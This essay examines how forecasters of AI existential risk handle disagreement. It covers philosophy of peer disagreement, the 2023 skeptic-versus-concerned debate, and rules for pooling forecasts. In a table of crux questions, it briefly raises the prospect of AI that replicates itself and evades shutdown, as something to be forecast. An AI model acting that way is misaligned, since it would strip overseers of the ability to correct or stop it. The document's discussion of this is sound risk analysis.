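On Kelly's view, if the reports support 20%, Ana can stay well above 2.9%, although her colleagues' opinions are still evidence and should probably move her somewhat. If the reports support 1%, she should have been near 1% before she heard from anyone. Likewise, Ben can stay low only if he has read the reports correctly.

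Neither forecaster can tell whether they have read the reports correctly, since one who has misread them may feel just as sure. Christensen imagines a doctor who works out a patient's dose and then learns that she herself has taken a drug that makes 99% of people err at such tasks. She has to ask someone to check the dose, even if she is in the 1% whom the drug doesn't affect. Similarly, an ordinary diner who disagrees with 17 expert calculators should lose confidence in his answer, even if it is right.

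Kelly's argument gives Ana a good reason to reread the reports, but not to assume she read them correctly the first time. Rereading helps only if it could reveal a mistake, so she might start from her colleagues' reasons instead of her own, or ask a colleague to look for the weakest step in her argument.

Ana and her colleagues could all be reasonable if the same evidence permits a range of answers. Kelly believes it often does, and that two people whose probabilities differ slightly may not need to revise them at all. But Ana's odds of a catastrophe are about 25 times those of her colleagues. Christensen points out that even if a range of answers is reasonable, a large enough disagreement suggests that someone is outside it.

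Philosophers have not settled the dispute. According to *More Hope for Conciliationism*, views like Elga's and Christensen's have received mostly negative attention since they appeared. This is awkward for their supporters, because anyone who accepts the equal weight view should become less confident in it on learning that equally able philosophers reject it (Weatherson 2013, *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*).

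### When nine people count as nine

If Ana's nine colleagues judged the evidence independently, she is probably the one who is wrong. Suppose each of the ten misreads such evidence 30% of the time, and either Ana or all nine of her colleagues have misread it. Ana is then about 880 times as likely to be the one who misread it. If eight of the nine copied the ninth, the odds are even, because only Ana and the ninth colleague have read the evidence.

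Elga accepts that if 99 peers have independently reached the same answer, your own opinion should hardly matter. But Elga also accepts that the number of peers counts only to the degree that they judged independently.

Under a simple version of this rule, people who took their view from someone else add no evidence for it. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objected in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that people who rely on the same source may still have checked whether it was trustworthy and watched for evidence against it. If so, their agreement is some evidence for the view, even though none of them reached it alone.

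Suppose Chloe wrote a report that concludes 1%, and Ana's eight other colleagues adopted its conclusion after reading it. A colleague who checks a report accepts a sound one 90% of the time and a flawed one 60% of the time, so one acceptance is 1.5 times as likely if the report is sound. If the eight checked it independently, their agreement multiplies the odds that it is sound by 1.5⁸, or about 26. If they all had the same training and would miss the same flaws, their agreement may multiply the odds by little more than 1.5. If they would have accepted anything Chloe wrote, it leaves the odds unchanged.

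Lackey's objection is therefore sound, but it supports the majority only if its members would have rejected a bad report. Ana can look for signs that they would have, for example whether any colleagues have rejected Chloe's other reports or corrected mistakes in this one. Ben should look for the same signs among his colleagues if their 20% comes from one famous argument for AI risk.

### When a group needs people who disagree

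Deferring can improve Ana's own forecast and still make her group's average worse, as looking at the crowd's forecast did on Estimize.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher described a similar conflict in how scientists choose what to work on in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Suppose ten researchers can study AI risk with either of two methods, and one researcher is enough to try each. The first method has a 60% chance of producing a reliable answer, and the second has an independent 30% chance. Anyone who only wants to use the better method will choose the first. If all ten do so, the group has a 60% chance of getting a reliable answer, but if one of them switches to the second, the chance rises to 72%.

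The researcher who switches to the less promising method may do so out of ambition, without believing that it is better. If everyone who succeeds with a method shares one prize, she can expect 6% of a prize if she joins the other nine and 30% if she works alone. Kitcher argued that such motives can lead a community to divide its work better than a pure desire for the truth would.

Disagreement can also last too long. Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) models scientists who see one another's results and repeatedly choose whichever of two methods looks better. If everyone sees every result, a few unlucky results can make them all abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups that share fewer results, or whose members start with strong opinions, take longer to agree but more often choose the better method.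 If both conditions hold, members may keep disagreeing long after they should have stopped.

Zollman's historical example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most researchers gave it up after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and it took decades for others to show that the theory was largely right. But *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that limiting communication helps only in a fairly narrow range of cases where the better method is hard to identify.

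AI forecasting also differs from Zollman's model, in which scientists who abandon a method stop learning about it. Forecasters can watch AI progress whatever they believe, so a dissenter helps the group mainly by doing work the majority would not do. Ana's 20% forecast may lead her to build tests for dangerous abilities, and Ben's 1% forecast may lead him to document where AI systems fail. Everyone can learn from either project, but they learn little if Ana and Ben only repeat their unusual forecasts.

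Ana can do this work without holding out against the majority. She could publish 20% as her independent impression and 4% as her all-things-considered view, and keep investigating the argument for 20%.

### What months of argument changed

People with opposing views of AI risk have changed them very little, even with months to argue and money to gain. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

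Participants who commented on the results partly blamed the format. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the subject. Another said they had never seen both people change their minds in a written thread they took part in, and had wanted to set up calls. A third suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn. According to another reader, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, so many of the experts missed part of the argument.

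The institute then tried again with fewer people and more support. In 2024, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They had recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups debated online and in video calls, usually with a moderator. They forecast the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

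| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Median skeptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Mean of skeptics | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Mean of concerned participants | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The median skeptic moved slightly toward the other group, but the skeptics' mean moved away from it. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they had done so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. They could have learned this without meeting a skeptic, so persuasion explains even less of the movement than the table suggests.

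When the organizers asked for the best arguments on each side, both groups described their opponents' case much as the opponents did, so misunderstanding alone does not explain their disagreement. The skeptics had more opportunity to be persuaded. They read essays on AI risk, questioned experts who worried about it, and spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group.

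The organizers had chosen people who already disagreed strongly, so other forecasters might change their forecasts more. The 22 participants also provided far fewer than 22 independent judgments. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. The skeptics had all taken part in the XPT and had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction.

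The skeptics and the concerned participants agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. The groups differed most about timing. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the skeptics expected this in 2450.

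The headline forecasts also left out some terrible outcomes, because a collapse had to last a million years to count as an existential catastrophe. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, who was about as worried as the concerned group, thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. But a broader definition does not remove the disagreement. The median skeptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 32%.

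### The questions they hoped would settle it

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to find questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. The organizers and participants came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. The table gives the median forecasts for five of them. "Risk if yes" is the chance of an existential catastrophe that people would give if the answer turned out to be yes:

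| By 2030 | Skeptics: chance of yes | Skeptics: risk if yes | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median XPT superforecaster gives AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
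| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |

The question about METR had the most potential to bring the groups together, but its answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

To be consistent, a person's present forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't give more than a 10% chance to reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. After the METR finding, the median skeptic's forecast would have risen tenfold to 1%, but the median concerned participant's would have been 25%.

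For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median skeptic would not have moved if the AI safety researchers had halved their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly assumed that people they trusted would move only on important new evidence. That is a sensible reason to follow them, but if every superforecaster waits for the median superforecaster to move, the median will never move.

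On any ordinary reading, one of the five questions is already settled, because AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Both groups had thought this unlikely by 2030, the concerned group even more so than the skeptics. But it should hardly affect their dispute, because the risks they said they would give in this case, 0.12% for the skeptics and 20% for the concerned group, are the same as their final medians.

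Most of the other questions run until 2030. The one about METR can be answered yes at any time, but the two sides may disagree on what would count. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked how hard evading shutdown must be for an AI's success to count. Running several copies that can replace one another might be enough, or the AI might have to break into secure computing clusters, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers.

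### Telling persistence from stubbornness

A dissenter has a strong case for holding out if she has evidence that the others lack. For example, she may work at an AI company and have seen unpublished test results, or she may have spent years installing industrial robots and know how often they fail outside the laboratory. She should share what she can. If the others study this evidence and still disagree, it no longer gives her an advantage over them.

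A feeling of special insight is not enough to justify holding out against the majority. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen suspected that he had an insight he could not communicate, because equally able people rejected his views. Christensen, who quotes him, replied that van Inwagen needed some reason to believe this other than the disagreement itself. Confidential evidence is harder to judge because colleagues can't inspect it, but they can still ask whether the dissenter's earlier hints about such evidence proved correct.

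A dissenter should also be able to explain how she reached her number. Here is how Ana and Ben might break down their forecasts, where each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AI far more capable than people by 2100 | 90% | 90% |
| It pursues goals that threaten humanity | 50% | 20% |
| People fail to stop it | 60% | 20% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 75% | 30% |
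| **All four** | **20%** | **1%** |

Ana's final number is 19 times Ben's, although they differ by at most a factor of three at each step. Their colleagues can now see what to argue about. Ana might learn from a biologist how hard it is to kill everyone, and Ben might learn from a security expert how poorly companies protect their computers. But anyone can invent percentages that multiply to the answer they want, so a model is more convincing if its author wrote it down before knowing the result or has used it successfully on other questions.

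Near-term predictions test whether a dissenter's model has predictive value. Suppose Ana gives a 40% chance that evaluators will find AI able to evade shutdown by 2030, and Ben gives 5%. If they do, the result favors Ana's forecast by 8 to 1. If they don't, it favors Ben's by only about 1.6 to 1. Someone who predicts that unlikely events won't happen needs many successes to show skill, so it would be unfair to dismiss Ben for lacking a single impressive one.

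Both should say in advance how they would change their estimates if evaluators find such an AI by 2030, and if they don't. If Ana would raise her estimate of the overall risk from 20% to 35% after such a finding, she must lower it to 10% if there is none, or her forecasts will contradict each other. If Ben would go from 1% to 6% after a finding, he only needs to drop to about 0.7% without one. It would be stubborn for Ana to stay at 20% if 2030 passes without a finding and she has no other new evidence, or for Ben to decide after a finding that the test never mattered.

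Forecasters who disagree with the majority about AGI timelines can hold on to their view without examining its errors. One who expects AGI next year may postpone the date by a year every year without questioning the method behind the forecast, and one who expects it in 2070 may make the definition of AGI harder to meet each time AI passes a test. Changing a date or a definition can be reasonable, but the forecaster should explain what the earlier forecast got wrong.

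Dissenters also need to know the opposing case well enough to state it in terms their opponents accept. If Ana thinks skeptics are unworried only because they haven't heard of superhuman AI, or Ben thinks researchers are worried only because they have watched too many films, they have not yet considered the best reasons to change their minds. This test can expose stubbornness, but it cannot settle who is right, since both groups in the 2023 debate largely passed it and remained far apart.

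The majority should have to pass the same checks. If Ana's nine colleagues can defend their 1% only by pointing to one another, they give her little reason to change her forecast. The same is true of Ben's colleagues and their 20%.

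## What each way of combining forecasts does to a dissenter

Anyone who wants a single number from a divided group has to choose a rule for combining its forecasts, and the rule decides how much a dissenter counts. Suppose nine people give AI a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and Ella gives it 50%. The table shows what four common rules make of these ten forecasts, and of a reversed panel in which nine people say 50% and Ben says 1%:

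| Rule | Nine say 1%, Ella says 50% | Nine say 50%, Ben says 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 50% |
| Trimmed mean | 1% | 50% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 38.7% |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.9% | 45.1% |

The median is the middle forecast or, in a group of ten, the average of the middle two. It would be 1% whether Ella said 2% or 99%. Even if three of the nine joined her at 50%, the median would stay at 1%, while the arithmetic mean would rise to 20.6%. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest, so it excludes Ella's forecast when she is the only dissenter.

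The arithmetic mean is (9 × 1% + 50%)/10, or 5.9%. The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so 1% becomes 1/99 and 50% becomes 1. The tenth root of the product of the ten odds is (1/99)^0.9, or about 0.016, which corresponds to a probability of 0.016/1.016, or 1.6%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result.

The arithmetic mean gives Ella more influence than the geometric mean of odds does, and gives Ben less. If Ben said one in a million instead of 1%, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 38.7% to 20%. Someone who chooses the rule after seeing the forecasts can therefore help whichever dissenter they prefer.

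A single forecast of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero, whatever the other forecasts are. Adamczewski had this problem with the ESPAI survey, where many respondents' fitted curves were practically at 0% or 100% in almost any year. Winsorizing, one remedy, replaces the most extreme forecasts with milder ones, for example by counting everything below 1% as 1%. But the choice of limit largely determines the answer. To get roughly the same result as the arithmetic mean, Adamczewski had to set the limits at about 10% and 90%. That seemed too strict, since respondents had been asked when milestones would be 10% and 90% likely.

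### Noisy readings and rival hypotheses

Each rule suits a different explanation of why people disagree. Suppose ten people try to estimate the probability that the available evidence justifies, but make random mistakes. If their mistakes in log-odds are independent, equally large on average and as often too high as too low, the geometric mean of odds is a natural choice. If a few people make wild mistakes, such as misreading the question, the median or the trimmed mean is safer. But these two rules discard a well-informed dissenter's forecast as readily as a typing error.

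A forecast of 50% is especially hard to interpret because it can mean "I have no idea". *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) considers an AI system that forecasts each question five times. If four forecasts are near 95% and the fifth run fails and returns 50%, the arithmetic mean drops by about 9 points and the log-odds average by only about 4. The geometric mean likewise gives Ella's 50% little influence, which is appropriate if she lacks information but not if she has studied the question for years and considers a catastrophe as likely as not.

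Suppose there are ten equally plausible theories of how advanced AI would behave, exactly one of which is true. Nine imply a 1% risk and one, Ella's, implies 50%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%, which is the arithmetic mean. About 85% of that risk comes from Ella's theory, but none of her contribution is reflected in the median, which is 1%. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that averaging is exact in such cases. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses a similar situation, in which one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the reader doesn't know whom to trust.

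The weights in such an average should reflect how plausible each theory is, which may have little to do with how many people hold it. If Ella's nine colleagues all rely on the same theory, there are only two theories to compare. A reader who finds them equally plausible should put the risk at 25.5%, and one who thinks Ella's theory has a 2% chance of being true should put the risk at about 2%.

The third possibility is that everyone starts from the same probability and then finds independent evidence. In that case, none of the four rules in the table is right. Each person's evidence should multiply the odds, and the group should count the starting point only once. If π is the starting probability and o₁ to oₙ are the odds that n people end up with, the correct odds are:

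o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ × [(1 − π)/π]ⁿ⁻¹

The result depends heavily on π. If all ten people started at 1%, the nine have found no evidence either way and Ella has found strong evidence of danger, so the right answer is 50%. If they all started at 2%, each of the nine has found evidence that roughly halves the odds, and the right answer is about 0.2%. If they all started at 50%, Ella has found no evidence either way, and the right answer is less than one in a hundred quadrillion. Hardly anyone would use this formula for forecasts of AI risk, because the forecasters have no agreed starting point and share much of their evidence. The formula still shows that the same ten forecasts can justify almost any conclusion between zero and 50%.

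Choosing the wrong rule can be expensive. Tammet and colleagues simulated bets based on two people's forecasts. When the evidence was independent, a bettor who averaged the probabilities had only about 54% as much money after ten typical rounds as one who multiplied the odds. Multiplying the odds when the forecasts described rival possibilities cost almost as much. Taking the geometric mean of the odds lost only about 1% when the forecasts described rival possibilities, but nearly 40% when the evidence was independent.

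The rules usually give similar results on ordinary questions, because few forecasters are as far from the others as Ella. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that forecasts each question ten times. Its average squared error was 0.1140 with the mean, 0.1142 with a trimmed mean and 0.1138 with the median. A "supervisor" program that resolved disagreements between the forecasts did substantially better than the mean. With human forecasters, who differ more, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median of thirty tournament forecasts was generally more accurate than the mean. Neither result shows which rule is best for a question like Ella's, where the choice of rule changes the answer by a factor of six.

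### Extremizing

Averages can be too close to 50% when people have different evidence. Suppose Ben and Chloe start from even odds and each finds independent evidence that favors yes by 4 to 1. Both forecast 80%, so any average of their forecasts is also 80%, but their combined evidence favors yes by 16 to 1, or about 94%. Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the average away from 50%, usually by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor greater than one. In this example, a factor of 2 gives the correct 94%. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies from 2014 in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

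If Ben and Chloe had read the same report instead, 80% would already be right, and a factor of 2 would count the report twice. When they share only some of their evidence, a smaller factor works only on average. Suppose both read a report that favors yes by 4 to 1, and each also has private evidence that favors no by 3 to 1. Each then forecasts 57%. The correct odds are 4 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 4 to 9, which is 31%. Extremizing by any factor would push the combined forecast above 57%, further from the correct answer.

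Tammet and colleagues simulated this kind of situation, giving each forecaster one shared and one private piece of evidence. The best single factor was 1.2, but it still left a sizable error. To do better, an organizer would need to know which evidence the forecasters shared.

Extremizing by a factor of 2 lowers the geometric mean of odds for Ella's panel from 1.6% to about 0.03%. This treats the nine forecasts of 1% as largely separate evidence of safety, and the adjustment would be the same if eight of the nine had copied the ninth. It also assumes that people who knew nothing would say 50%. If they would say 1% instead, the average should move away from 1%, and the same factor would raise it from 1.6% to 2.5%. Whether extremizing weakens or strengthens Ella's influence therefore depends on the starting point.

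The results for AI questions are mixed. Metaculus compared its community prediction with the "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to people with good records and extremized the result. On 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, the Metaculus Prediction had the better Brier score, 0.182 compared with 0.207. On 88 questions with numerical answers, such as dates, it did slightly worse, with an error of 0.103 compared with 0.096 on a similar scale. One of the analysts commented that the community had been overconfident on the numerical questions where it did worst, and that extremizing had increased the overconfidence. Because the Metaculus Prediction also changed the weights, the comparison doesn't show how much extremizing alone helped or hurt.

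### Weights based on shared errors

An organizer who knows how strongly people's errors are correlated can calculate how much weight a dissenter deserves. Suppose each of the ten forecasters has an error with variance s². The errors of Ella's nine colleagues have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, while Ella's error is independent of theirs. By the formula for correlated errors, the average of the nine has an error variance of s²(0.8 + 0.2/9), or 0.822·s². If Ella receives weight w and the others share the rest equally, the variance of the combined error is:

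w²·s² + (1 − w)²·0.822·s²

The variance of the combined forecast is smallest when Ella's weight is w = 0.822/(0.822 + 1), or about 45%, and each of the other nine gets about 6%. The variance is then 0.451·s², compared with 0.676·s² if all ten had equal weights and 0.822·s² if the organizer left Ella out.

Ella should get a large weight even if she is less accurate than the others. If the variance of her error is k times theirs, her best weight is 0.822/(0.822 + k). This falls to 10%, an equal share, only when k reaches 7.4, at which point her typical error is 2.7 times a colleague's. The same calculation applies to Ben when he expects less danger than everyone else.

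The weight is sensitive to the assumption that the dissenter's error is independent. If Ella is as accurate as her colleagues but her error has a correlation of 0.4 with each of theirs, perhaps because they have read some of the same reports, her weight drops only to 41%. If the correlation is the same but her typical error is twice as large as theirs, her weight falls below 1%.

The calculation also assumes that everyone is right on average, since no set of weights can correct an error that all ten share. It leaves open whether the organizer should average probabilities or log-odds. A 45% weight for Ella gives 23% when applied to probabilities and 7.4% when applied to log-odds. Log-odds fit the assumptions better, because a forecast can be 10 percentage points above a probability of 1% but not 10 points below it.

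The forecasts may cast doubt on the claim that Ella is as accurate as her colleagues. If each person's odds were typically off by a factor of about 2.7, a gap as large as the one between Ella's forecast and the average of the nine would occur in fewer than one in a thousand panels. Either everyone's errors are much larger, or someone, possibly Ella, is less accurate than the formula assumes.

Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, measured such correlations among models that had predicted COVID-19 cases in the United States. The models' errors had an average correlation of about 0.60. When the models were divided into three groups of similar ones, the correlation within groups was 0.82. Combining the models brought little benefit over using the best one. The official combined forecast had 66% of the error of a forecast that assumed no change, while the best single model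 had 67%.

Dudley and Eisenberg exaggerate how much better independent models would have done. They calculate that 28 independent models, each with 95% of the error of the no-change forecast, would have had only 3% of that error when combined. They divide the error by 28, but averaging divides the variance by 28 and the typical error by only the square root of 28, about 5.3. The combined figure should therefore be about 18%, which would still have been a great improvement.

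They recommend first combining similar models with each other and then combining the groups. For Ella's panel, this could mean treating the nine as one group and Ella as another, which would give her half the weight. Averaging the two groups would then give 9% using log-odds and 25.5% using probabilities. But giving people more weight for being different also gives more weight to those who are wrong in unusual ways. Dudley and Eisenberg therefore require that a model at least beat a simple method, such as assuming no change, though a forecast of human extinction can't be tested this way in time to be useful.

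Teams of AI forecasters can follow the same pattern. Aitchison and colleagues combined two similar models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with Mantic's own forecasting model. The best mixture gave Mantic's model 56% of the weight.

### Weights based on past performance

Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) describes a method that risk analysts use when experts disagree about quantities nobody can yet observe. The experts first answer "seed" questions, whose answers the organizer already knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

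Each expert receives two scores. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance, and the information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. The organizer then uses these weights to average the experts' answers to the real question.

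With 20 seed questions, an expert whose ranges miss the truth twice, the expected number, can get a calibration score of 1. An expert with four misses can still score 0.62, but one with eight can score at most about 0.006. If Ella missed two, each of her colleagues missed eight, and everyone's ranges were equally narrow, she would get about 95% of the weight and the panel's forecast would be close to 48%. If she missed eight and they each missed two, she would get less than 0.1% of the weight. Cooke's method can therefore give a dissenter almost complete control of the forecast or remove her entirely. It doesn't account for copying, so if her nine colleagues all got their answers from one excellent source, each would still receive a full share of the weight.

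Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, tested the method on 33 studies. They set the weights using most of the seed questions and checked the results on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies on a measure that combines calibration with information. This is good evidence that experts' performance on seed questions predicts their performance on similar questions, but weaker evidence that it predicts their performance on the real questions, which may be harder.

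Organizers could find plenty of seed questions about AI, such as next year's test scores or company revenues, but someone who predicts those well may know little about whether people could control a superhuman AI. In the XPT, participants' accuracy on resolved questions was unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk, so weighting participants by accuracy would probably not have moved the group's estimate much.

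Cooke's method judges experts one at a time. *Identifying expertise to extract the wisdom of crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) proposed judging them by what they add to the group. For every settled question, the organizer calculates the crowd's score with and without a given person. The average difference is that person's contribution. People with negative contributions get no weight, and the rest get weight in proportion to their contributions.

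This can favor a dissenter whose own forecasts are poor. Suppose that on many questions, nine people say 1% and Ella says 50%. The crowd's average is 1% without her and 5.9% with her. Including her improves the crowd's Brier score if the events happen more than about 3.5% of the time, which is halfway between the two averages. If they happen 4% of the time, Ella's own forecasts are terrible and her colleagues' are fairly good, but including her still moves the average closer to 4%.

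Budescu and Chen tested their weights on 1,233 people's forecasts of almost 200 current events and then on economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank. The weights did better than both equal weights and weights based on each person's own accuracy. But the method needs many settled questions, particularly when the events are rare. Among 100 such events forecast by Ella and her colleagues, about one would happen if the colleagues were right and about four if the true rate were 4%, so one or two lucky outcomes could decide whether she gets any weight.

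AI forecasters answer enough questions for researchers to learn such weights reliably. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two weaker forecasters could together match the best one in their group. It used forecasts from 70 AI forecasters on ForecastBench, in 16 groups that each had more than 1,000 questions in common. With weights learned from earlier data, at least one weaker pair matched the best forecaster in 11 of the 16 groups, and the best pair came within 5% of the best forecaster's Brier score in all 16. Each group had about 70 pairs, so some may have succeeded by luck. Adding more models did not consistently help.

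Someone without a long record might still be judged by the quality of their reasons. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* tested whether scores for people's written explanations could pick out the forecasts worth combining. The tests kept the ten or twenty forecasts with the highest-scoring explanations out of thirty. These selections improved on the median of all thirty less often than on the mean, which suggests that the median was already removing many of the poorly explained forecasts.

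### Looking for a minority that knows more

Some methods need no track record because they look for signs of an informed minority in the answers to a single question. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask people for their own answer and for the percentage of others they think will agree. The organizer then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one more people gave than the group predicted.

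Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people know Philadelphia is a large, historic city, so they wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most people to get it wrong. Since both groups expect many people to say yes, "no" turns out to be more popular than predicted.

Suppose 60% of people would say yes if the true answer were no, and 90% would say yes if it were yes. People know these figures but aren't sure which case they are in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. If the answer is no, only 60% will say yes, fewer than predicted. A majority vote would choose yes either way. Prelec and colleagues also proved that no method can always find the right answer from people's votes and confidence alone, because two questions with opposite answers can produce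 the same votes and confidence.

In tests on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the surprisingly popular rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for the capitals and 14% for general knowledge. The artworks show how shared information can hide what individuals know. Art professionals know that most works are cheap, so they hesitate to call any one work expensive. For a work worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. In effect, the surprisingly popular rule needed only about a quarter of the votes to classify a work as expensive.

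All of these questions already had answers that some people could know. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tried the rule on future events and compared it with a majority vote and with the forecasts of the statistics website FiveThirtyEight:

| Events and forecasters | Majority | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
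|---|---|---|---|
| Football games, students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Football games, best fifth on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| US elections, everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| US elections, top scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| Basketball games, mostly fans and bettors | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The rule helped a little when people had tested as knowledgeable about the subject. Among those who only rated themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, it lowered the share of correct election forecasts from 77% to 72%. The gains were small enough to be luck. The rule's best result on a large number of events was in the basketball study, where it gained 6.5 games out of 465.

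Applying the rule to AI risk is difficult. The organizer would first have to turn the forecasts into votes, for example by asking whether the risk is above 10%. In Ella's panel, 10% would say yes. The rule would select Ella's answer if the panelists had predicted, on average, that 5% would say yes, and her colleagues' answer if they had predicted 15%. With only ten people, the result would be weak evidence about AI risk. Prelec and colleagues' guarantee applies to large groups whose members reason well from their evidence, and they acknowledge that the rule will fail if this evidence is misleading.

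A view can also be more common than expected without being true. If 5% of people believe in a hoax and everyone else thinks that only 2% do, the hoax is surprisingly popular. The minority in the Philadelphia example know a fact that would change the others' minds, but neither side in the 2023 debate about AI risk turned out to have such a fact.

Palley and Soll (2019) developed a similar correction for numerical forecasts in *Extracting the wisdom of crowds when information is shared*. They also ask people for their own estimate and for their prediction of the others' average. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2040, but everyone has read a report that suggests 2060. Each person also has private evidence, which on average points to 2040, and gives it as much weight as the report. The average forecast is therefore 2050.

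When people predict one another's forecasts, they know that everyone has read the report but can only guess what private evidence the others have. Their best guess is that it points to the date they expect themselves. On average, they therefore predict a group forecast of 2055, halfway between the report's 2060 and their own 2050. The actual average is five years earlier than predicted, which shows that the report has had too much influence. Palley and Soll's simplest correction moves the average another five years earlier, to 2045. An organizer who knew that people had given the report exactly half the weight could move it ten years earlier, to 2040.

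Palley and Soll found in several studies that corrections of this kind could be significantly more accurate than a simple average. For Ella's panel, the result depends on what the panelists know about one another. If all ten expect the others to say 1%, the average prediction is 1% and the average forecast is 5.9%, so the simplest correction raises the panel's forecast to 10.8%.

If the forecasters already know one another's forecasts, the correction does nothing. Each of the nine expects the others, who include Ella, to average 6.4%, and Ella expects them to average 1%. Their average prediction is 5.9%, the same as the average forecast. The surprisingly popular rule ends in a tie for the same reason. Both methods work only if people are surprised by what the others say, but many forecasters of AI risk have published their numbers and discussed one another's for years. An organizer would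 have to recruit people who haven't seen these forecasts and who may know less about AI.

Organizers can instead try to reduce how much information forecasters have in common. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on AI forecasters, giving each AI agent a different part of the evidence avoids herding and leads the agents to revise their forecasts more substantially than when they all see the same material. Human experts on AI risk have mostly read the same reports already, but an organizer could still ask each expert to investigate a different question before forecasting again.

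## Weighing dissent when data are scarce and the stakes are high

When a panel can't agree on how to combine its forecasts of rare disasters or distant dates, there are usually too few settled questions to judge from past accuracy whether to trust the dissenter or the majority. Governments and companies still have to decide what to do, and their decision can depend on whether they give one person's view a 1% or a 3% chance of being right.

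### How many questions it takes

Suppose Ella gives each of a series of independent events a 30% chance, the crowd gives each 10%, and a reader at first trusts both equally. Each event that happens triples the odds in Ella's favor, because she thought it three times as likely. Each event that doesn't happen multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. It is easier to add the logarithms of these factors than to multiply the factors. If Ella is right, 30% of the events happen, so the logarithm of the odds rises on average by this much per question:

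0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) = 0.330 − 0.176 = 0.154

The logarithm of 20 is 3.00, so it takes 3.00/0.154, or about 20 questions, to reach odds of 20 to 1. If Ella says 5% and the crowd says 0.5%, the average rise is only 0.071, and it takes about 42 questions. The same calculation gives the number needed when the lower forecast is right:

| Forecasts | Questions if the higher is right | Questions if the lower is right |
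|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 20 | 26 |
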